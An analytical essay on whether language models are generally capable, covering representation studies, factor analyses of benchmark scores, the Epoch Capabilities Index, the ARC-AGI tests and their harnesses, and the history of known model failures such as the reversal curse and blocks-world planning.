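
With a complete set of rules for last digits, a method like this would get any sum right as long as its estimate was off by less than 5. So whether a collection of rules amounts to a general ability depends partly on how many cases the rules cover.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues are more worried in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They suspect that standard training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one idea, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

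Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred these pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked, and one line of descent led to a skull. The researchers trained another network in the standard way to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks produced them differently. The bred network used largely the same computation for the left and right sides, and changing one of its weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing any one weight only distorted the picture.

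Both networks draw the skull perfectly, so they would score the same on a test of the finished picture. The difference matters only when someone wants to change the skull or build on it. Kumar and colleagues think the same could be true of a language model that does well on every benchmark.

The skull result may not apply to language models, however, because the trained network had only one picture to learn from. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry. GPT-3 may be an example of a language model that learned separate methods of addition for different objects. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects are. It may have learned a single method of addition, or just enough separate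 ones to cover the cases people try.

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most damage where training data are sparse, especially at the frontiers of knowledge. Epoch's research tasks fit that prediction fairly well, but the mathematical results of 2026 fit it badly because they involve open problems, which are at the frontier by definition. Repeated attempts and automatic checking may compensate for a fractured network. If so, fracture is less of an obstacle than the hypothesis implies, at least where checking is possible.

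Researchers have also found direct evidence of general mechanisms. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that Claude uses some of the same internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) for English, French and Chinese. ht0324 describes experiments in which researchers changed these features directly, replacing "antonym" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The change from antonym to synonym needed about the same strength in each language, which there would be no reason to expect if Claude had learned opposites separately in each one.

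The same family of models seems to have a shared mechanism for opposites but a patchwork of separate methods for addition. Some of a model's abilities may be more general than others, in which case it would be a mistake to call the whole model either general or a bag of tricks.

Written working makes the causes even harder to find, because a model can follow a general method on the page even if it does each step with narrow rules. For example, it can add numbers of any length if it knows the sums of single digits and keeps track of what it carries. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a possible case in which reasoning models had to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Valid and invalid strings differed in length, so the models could have used length as a shortcut. Their behaviour was more consistent with a stack, a general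 method that keeps a list of open brackets and removes the latest one whenever a bracket closes. The larger models also often mentioned stacks in their answers. This is what we would expect if they used a stack, but it doesn't prove that they did.

If narrow rules cause a failure, writing out the steps should help with tasks that have a known procedure, but much less with tasks like choosing a research question, where nobody can write the procedure down.

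### Telling the causes apart

Several of these explanations would fit an example from Kumar and colleagues. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list in all three attempts, but it failed every time with the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way". Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had separate procedures for numbers and words. But in each attempt GPT-4o replaced "I" with "you" or "we" and also changed "am" to agree with it, which the instructions didn't allow. "You am coming" is very improbable text, so the tendency towards probable answers would cause the same mistake.

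Testing the model on a list of seven unrelated words would distinguish between the two explanations. The list has no grammar to preserve, so if the model succeeded, its tendency to produce probable text would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If it still failed, separate procedures would be a better explanation.

Errors in letter counting have at least three possible causes. The first is that models read text as tokens, which hide the individual letters. But GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so missing spelling information can't have been the main obstacle for that model. The second is the probability of the answer. GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was a neighbouring one such as 29, and McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by comparing common numbers with rarer ones of about the same size. The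 third is that the model has to answer without working through the letters. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six newer models together answered 80.3% of letter-counting questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models got every question right either way.

That is an impressive improvement, although the test had only five different questions. Writing out the letters one by one gets around the tokens, replaces one hard count with many easy steps, and makes the model less likely to give a common number by default. Because the method works against every suspected cause, its success is little evidence of which one was responsible.

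The causes of more recent failures are harder to separate because the tasks are more complex. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch could have any of the four causes, and each would need a different experiment to test.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's style is rare in the training text | Ask for the same chart in a very common style | The model makes a clean chart |
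| The model has had no scored practice at design | Train a copy on charts that people have rated, then test it on new kinds of chart | The copy does better than the original |
| The model can't learn from feedback over time | Give it a designer's comments on 50 charts, and compare starting afresh each time, keeping notes and retraining it | Only retraining produces steady improvement |
| The model judges and makes charts by separate rules | Ask it to choose the better of two charts, then to make one | It chooses well but makes a cluttered chart |

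Anyone with access to the model could run the first and last experiments in an afternoon. The other two require retraining, which for a model like Fable 5.1 may be possible only with Anthropic's help.

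## Testing whether abilities rise together

If one general ability underlies a language model's skills, models that are better at one task should usually be better at others too. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently found that it is even stronger in language models. But a group of models can show the pattern perfectly even if none of them is general, so the finding is weaker evidence that the models are nearly general than it may seem.

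### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. Researchers measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation that these scores share.

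Factor analysis uses a table of correlations to find a common factor. The table below covers four of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used to compare 591 language models.

| | Everyday scenes | Word problems | European history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |

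All the correlations are positive, and the simplest explanation is that one hidden factor affects all four tests. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. If the tests had nothing else in common, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72. A program searches for the loadings whose products best match the table. If some tests still correlate more than the loadings predict, researchers can add another factor or allow for a separate link between those tests. Ilić and Gignac allowed for a link between the European and US history tests, which had a correlation of 0.97.

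Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The average of these squares is the factor's overall share, which is usually 40 to 50% in people. Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. For the four tests above, this sum captures about 82%. This method usually gives higher figures than factor analysis because it also counts variation peculiar to one test.

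A general factor in test scores doesn't have to come from a single mental capacity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical pattern from such a capacity. Some psychologists accept the pattern but doubt that the capacity exists. In one of their theories, each test draws on many small abilities, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them. A language model built from many narrow rules could produce a general factor in the same way.

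### What researchers have found in models

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested were much weaker than today's. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed models from around the time of GPT-3 and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to predict text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so the abilities didn't always improve together. But the study included only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

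Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing used in training.

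Researchers have found much the same pattern in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind scores on ten popular benchmarks, but treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for frontier models and found that two numbers per model were enough to describe most of the differences between the models. They could use a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other published scores with a typical error of about four points.

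In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026 that included benchmarks of paid professional work. In a standard test, only one factor was stronger than random data would produce. But when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, three factors usually did slightly better than one. So the differences that a single factor leaves out are not all noise.

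| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for the first component, 97% for the first three |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
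| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133, with 23% of the scores available | Over 90% for two factors, on benchmarks the models share |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |

The percentages depend on the method and the choice of tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu mentions another study from 2026 that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in 60 models.

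Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group had only four models, so one unusual model could have changed the result. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a much larger and more recent sample, shows little sign of this decline.

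### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the fact that scores rise together to place models on one scale, even if they never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks that contribute to the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

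C is the model's capability, its score on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the available results, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

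For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. If a model's index rose from 140 to 150, its expected score would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The index is a good summary of how models compare, but it gives each model only one number, so it can't show uneven abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it, although Astra was much better at controlling a simulated humanoid and Fable did much better on Epoch's own work. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field.

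The index also can't be used to measure how far a model is from AGI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on statistical assumptions, so two ten-point gains needn't represent the same amount of progress. People are also hard to place on the scale, because no single scale can rank both people and models correctly on tests where their strengths differ. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI.

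Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in an earlier set of scores after removing the main component, which captured about half the variation. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and other tasks with many steps, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

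Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

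### Why correlation across models isn't generality within one

Suppose four models and a typical person take two tests, each scored out of 100.

| Test-taker | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 2 |
| Model B | 40 | 4 |
| Model C | 60 | 6 |
| Model D | 80 | 8 |
| Typical person | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between the models' scores is exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all of the variation. But the best model scores only a tenth as high as the person on the second test. If the trend continued, a later model that got full marks on the first test would get only 10 on the second.

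The correlation doesn't show this because it depends only on how many standard deviations each model is above or below the models' average on each test. Model D is 1.34 standard deviations above average on both, so its scores of 80 and 8 count as equally good. Including people in the comparison would reveal the gap, but the studies in the table above compared models only with other models.

Models can also be general without showing a general factor. If four models all scored about 80 on every test a person could take, the small differences between them might be random. Scores on different tests would then be almost uncorrelated, and factor analysis would find no general factor, even though all four models were about as general as a person. A general factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for any one model to be general.

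This follows partly from what psychologists mean by general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac point out that the human general factor appears at every level of ability, so they treat artificial general ability as a pattern of correlations rather than a human level of performance. By that definition, a group of quite weak models can show general ability. That use of the term is reasonable, but such models could still be far from AGI.

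Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. For example, every model failed the simulated laundry task completely, so their scores on it didn't vary and couldn't be correlated with anything else. Researchers would have to leave that task out, although it shows one of the clearest gaps between models and people.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Even the correlation may be due in large part to how the models were chosen. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones tend to know more words, because older children are taller and have had longer to learn. For models, the equivalent of age is release date or size. In its analysis of benchmark correlations, Epoch AI gives the example of METR's tests, which cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

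Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, removing the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. In *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) similarly found that larger models had much higher values on the general factor, but that size had little effect on most of the skills specific to one benchmark. One of these skills, following instructions, depended on how developers had trained a model and hardly at all on its size.

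Release date explains only part of why abilities rise together in newer models. When Zhu adjusted for it, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from about 75% to 60%. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models released at about the same time still tend to be good or bad at many things together. Adjusting for the date may also remove too much, because later models really are better.

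But what remains could have a common cause other than a general ability. A developer with a larger budget can buy more computing power, collect more data and set up more practice environments, which would improve many separate abilities at once. Developers also train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods, so a gap in that text is likely to affect all their models.

Many models are also near-copies of one another, which makes the samples less informative than their size suggests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591 by removing those that seemed too similar. Most of the entries Hardy and colleagues studied were variants of a few original models. Counting each variant separately is like testing a few large families and treating every member as independent evidence about human intelligence.

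The choice of benchmarks also matters. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if some score higher than others, so researchers have little reason to keep using one on which no model improves. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks. Both effects favour benchmarks on which scores rise. Practical limits narrow the selection further. Zhu left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it, and none of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's accurate predictions apply only to benchmarks on which at least eight models have already been tested.

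Finally, a test may measure different things in people and in models. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the models' scores didn't form those groups. The test on everyday scenes correlated at only 0.45 with elementary mathematics, though they had classed both as reasoning, and at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading.

The difference can be even larger with questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological instruments. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers but 9 to 16% in people's. A test that works well for people can therefore mostly measure something else in models. The result doesn't show that benchmarks have the same fault, because these instruments don't measure ability.

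### Results that would favour each reading

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data, to see whether the scores follow the main dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell what is unusual. People should take the test too because, as in the example of the four models, scores that follow the main dimension may still be far below a human level.

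Suppose researchers wrote 50 varied tests that most people pass, kept them private, and gave them to every new frontier model released over two years. The near-general reading would gain support if scores on most of the tests rose along with the index and approached the human level, even though nobody had trained the models for them. A few scores near zero would still fit that reading if they had an obvious common cause, such as the lack of lasting memory, and rose together once developers addressed it.

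The different-competence reading would gain support if the index kept rising while most of the new scores stayed low, or if each new score rose only after developers had trained models on that kind of task. The new scores could also rise in step with the index, but so slowly that models would reach the limit of existing benchmarks long before they matched people on the new tests. The correlation would then be high, as in the four-model example, but it would be no reason to think AGI was close.

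## Following known failures over time

A study like that would take two years, but researchers have documented language models' failures for much longer, and many of the old tests are still available. Later scores on those tests can help show whether general progress removed the failures or developers had to fix each one separately. If every failure needs its own fix, the distance to AGI depends on how many remain, which nobody knows.

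### Four outcomes for a failure

A model may stop making a known mistake because it has improved overall, or because developers targeted that particular failure or benchmark in training. In other cases, the model succeeds only with tools or a special harness, or it still fails.

A higher score on the original test fits any of the first three outcomes, so testers need new versions of the test to tell them apart. Suppose a model that used to fail at planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks now succeeds. A tester could write new block puzzles, restate the same problem with containers at a port, and remove any planning software from the harness.

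| What happened | New block puzzles | The same problem at a port | New block puzzles without added software |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Targeted training | Succeeds | Does much worse | Succeeds |
| Tools or a special harness | Succeeds | Succeeds if the software fits | Fails |
| Still open | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A model can't have memorised the answers to new block puzzles, but it may have practised on similar ones, since a developer can generate millions of them for training. The port version is therefore the most informative, though it isn't decisive. The developer may have trained the model on ports too, and a model that has practised in enough settings may develop a general ability to plan.

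### Three versions of ARC

The ARC tests are the best case to follow because their designers write new versions as models catch up. ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet started with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and an annual contest. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, in keeping with Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills.

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples, typically three, of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every area fully enclosed by a green outline turns yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other answers doesn't help, and three examples are too few for a model to learn the rule statistically.

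ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles in the same format that take more steps of reasoning to solve. In one of its puzzles, a key pairs each colour with a number of holes, and the solver recolours other shapes by counting their holes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

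ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are meant to test exploration and the choice of goals, which puzzles with worked examples don't require.

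The scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for the earliest models, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the results for May 2025, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest scores for the third version's two setups.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
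|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | | |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | | | |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

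Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% in November, and Faisal gives 81.2%.

Language models did poorly on the first version for about five years. Scores on the second rose from 3% to over 90% in 14 months, and models beat the third in less than six months, at least on the adapted setup.

The percentages for ARC-AGI-3 don't mean the share of games won. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is:

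level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. The models that scored below 1% in March were therefore barely getting through the levels designed to teach the game. A model that matched people on the first four levels and never finished the fifth would score 66.7%, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra scored on the standard setup.

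ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder for both people and AI, so even the 62.7% was probably better than the average tester would have done.

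ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people more directly. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. This surprised the designers, who had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could win.

### Why the ARC scores rose

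Part of the rise came from a real change in what models do. Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1 however large they were, and scores rose sharply only when models began to reason at length before answering. Chollet said the December 2024 version of o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. However, OpenAI had trained that version on the public puzzles, and its best score of 87.5% took 172 times as much computing as its score of 75.7%.

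Spending more also helped on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro draft, check and revise its solutions. The model's score rose from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

The designers also suspect that models had trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private, so developers can't train on the answers. But they can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After a model has trained on millions of these, a private puzzle may no longer be very new to it.

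Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, without being told which colour each number stands for. Gemini nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. Chollet and colleagues say that they can't measure how much training on the data helped or tell whether it was deliberate.

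The next version of a test is a useful check on the previous one. When o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, it got only 3% on puzzles with the same format and somewhat harder rules, so its skill did not generalize far. Smaller models showed a similar gap in autumn 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% in November. These models may have learned a lot about coloured-grid puzzles but much less about exploring an unfamiliar world. However, the two tests require different abilities, so the gap alone doesn't prove that developers had trained for the easier one.

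A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can also be partly due to the test's setup. In the spring, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of mistake behind their scores of less than 1%. OpenAI then examined how its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

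OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised the record when it got too long. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much output. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much higher score from the same model with a harness called Schema, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

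| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Keeping its reasoning and summarising the record | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The second row is better evidence of the model's own ability than the third. Anyone can use OpenAI's two settings, and neither is specific to these games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings for those reasons, provided that developers disclose the settings and the cost. Schema's approach may be just as general, but its designers built it for ARC-AGI-3 and tested it on public games.

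In an earlier experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, because the strategy people had supplied suited some games and didn't help with others.

The same question arose when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September and OpenAI announced that the AGI era had begun. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that news coverage compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard setup and Astra the adapted one. The setup made a large difference. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort.

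Constantin is right about the comparison, but the title overstates the case. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records, as OpenAI's setup for Sol had done. Sol scored only 38.3% with those settings, on the easier public games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

We don't know what OpenAI changed. It could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games, a possibility that the ARC-AGI-3 paper had warned about, or Astra could be better at learning by trial and error. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, which could reflect either a general advance at all three companies or training aimed at the same famous test. The rapid improvement at Slay the Spire over the same six months is some evidence for a general advance in games, but developers also had reasons to train on popular games,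 which weakens that evidence.

The results of much smaller systems show that a high ARC score doesn't require general intelligence, although a low one may still reveal that something is missing. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can't hold a conversation or do anything else of general use. In the 2026 contest, where entries have to run without an internet connection, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24% the year before.

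Astra's success also cost more than people's. The adapted run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one completed. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so expense is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle.

On balance, general improvement explains at least part of the rise on all three versions, and practice on similar tasks probably explains some of the rest, especially on the first two. A model that can keep its own reasoning has overcome the earlier failure on ARC-AGI-3, but one that has to choose what to write down has only partly overcome it. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, is supposed to measure whether models can invent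 new ideas.

### Pronouns, reversed facts and stacked blocks

Other well-known failures had different histories. One of the oldest is the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed as a test of common sense in 2012. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so the designers thought a program would need to know something about trophies and suitcases.

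The best program in a 2016 contest got 58%, not far above guessing. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions, and it then got about 90% of the original questions right. But GPT-3 scored 88% the next year without this targeted training, and later models also did well on WinoGrande's harder questions, so general improvement would have closed the gap anyway.

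In a paper written with Marcus and others, Davis and Morgenstern accepted that models had beaten the test but denied that the models had common sense. Later evidence gave them some support, since Karpathy could still find a model that advised walking to a car wash years after models could tell whether a pronoun referred to the trophy or the suitcase. The test had measured one use of common sense, and its designers had assumed that a model that passed would also have the rest.

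The reversal curse is a failure to learn a fact in both directions. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same failure with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

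The likely reason is that training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't make A more probable after B. Developers can avoid this by also training on reversed versions of the text, as researchers at Meta showed in 2024. Models also have little trouble reversing a fact given in the prompt. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models did this much more reliably than they reversed facts learned through training.

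A current model may well know whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer was, but Berglund and colleagues made her well known as Tom Cruise's mother, so a correct answer would not be evidence about whether the reversal curse persists. The right test is to invent new people, train a model on facts about them in one direction, and ask about those facts in the other. Outsiders can run this test only on models they are able to train. The known remedies are targeted training and putting the fact in the context window, so the underlying weakness may remain. It would matter most for continual learning, where a model has to learn new facts from a few mentions.

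Progress in planning with blocks looks more like general improvement. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench in 2022, with puzzles in which a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. They also made a "mystery" version that keeps each puzzle's logic but replaces words such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated ones such as "attack" and "feast". GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the mystery ones.

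In 2024, the same group tested an early version of o1. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the mystery ones, but only about 24% of longer puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. Like the port in the earlier example, the rise on the mystery version is important because training on ordinary block puzzles alone would not have helped much with "attack" and "feast". A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many newly generated planning problems as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when the researchers scrambled the names, though the drop was smaller than for older models.

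No model managed to load a washing machine in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test in November 2026, and the test doesn't show whether seeing the clothes or handling them is harder. We have only one dated result for this task, so we can't yet call the failure persistent, especially since ARC-AGI-3 looked just as hopeless in March.

### Which failures people choose to follow

Somebody thought each of these cases was worth publishing, and that affects how much we can learn from them. Critics look for tasks that models fail. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and a critic asks each one once and publishes the 50 or so failures. If someone later asks the same model those 50 questions, it will get about 25 right and seem to have improved, even though it hasn't changed.

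ARC Prize openly selects tasks that are hard for AI. Its low starting scores therefore show only that its designers could find such tasks, not how well models do on new tasks in general.

Developers create the opposite bias when they train on failures that become famous. Suppose models have 1,000 failures, 20 of them famous. If developers repair those 20 and general improvement removes 300 of the others, anyone who follows only the famous ones will conclude that every failure gets fixed, when the true share is 32%.

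The ARC tests are exposed to this problem too. ARC Prize notes that all four leading American labs now publish ARC scores with their models, and five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3. This gives the labs a strong reason to do well, though it doesn't mean they influenced the scoring, which uses private games. The Decoder argues that labs will optimise for almost any target once it matters to their marketing, and that a model can reach it without thinking like a person.

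A fairer sample would use tasks that someone chose without knowing how models would do on them. Epoch AI came close by testing models on its own work. But it dropped a chart-making task once a model could usually do it. If it keeps dropping tasks for this reason, its average will make progress look slower than it is.

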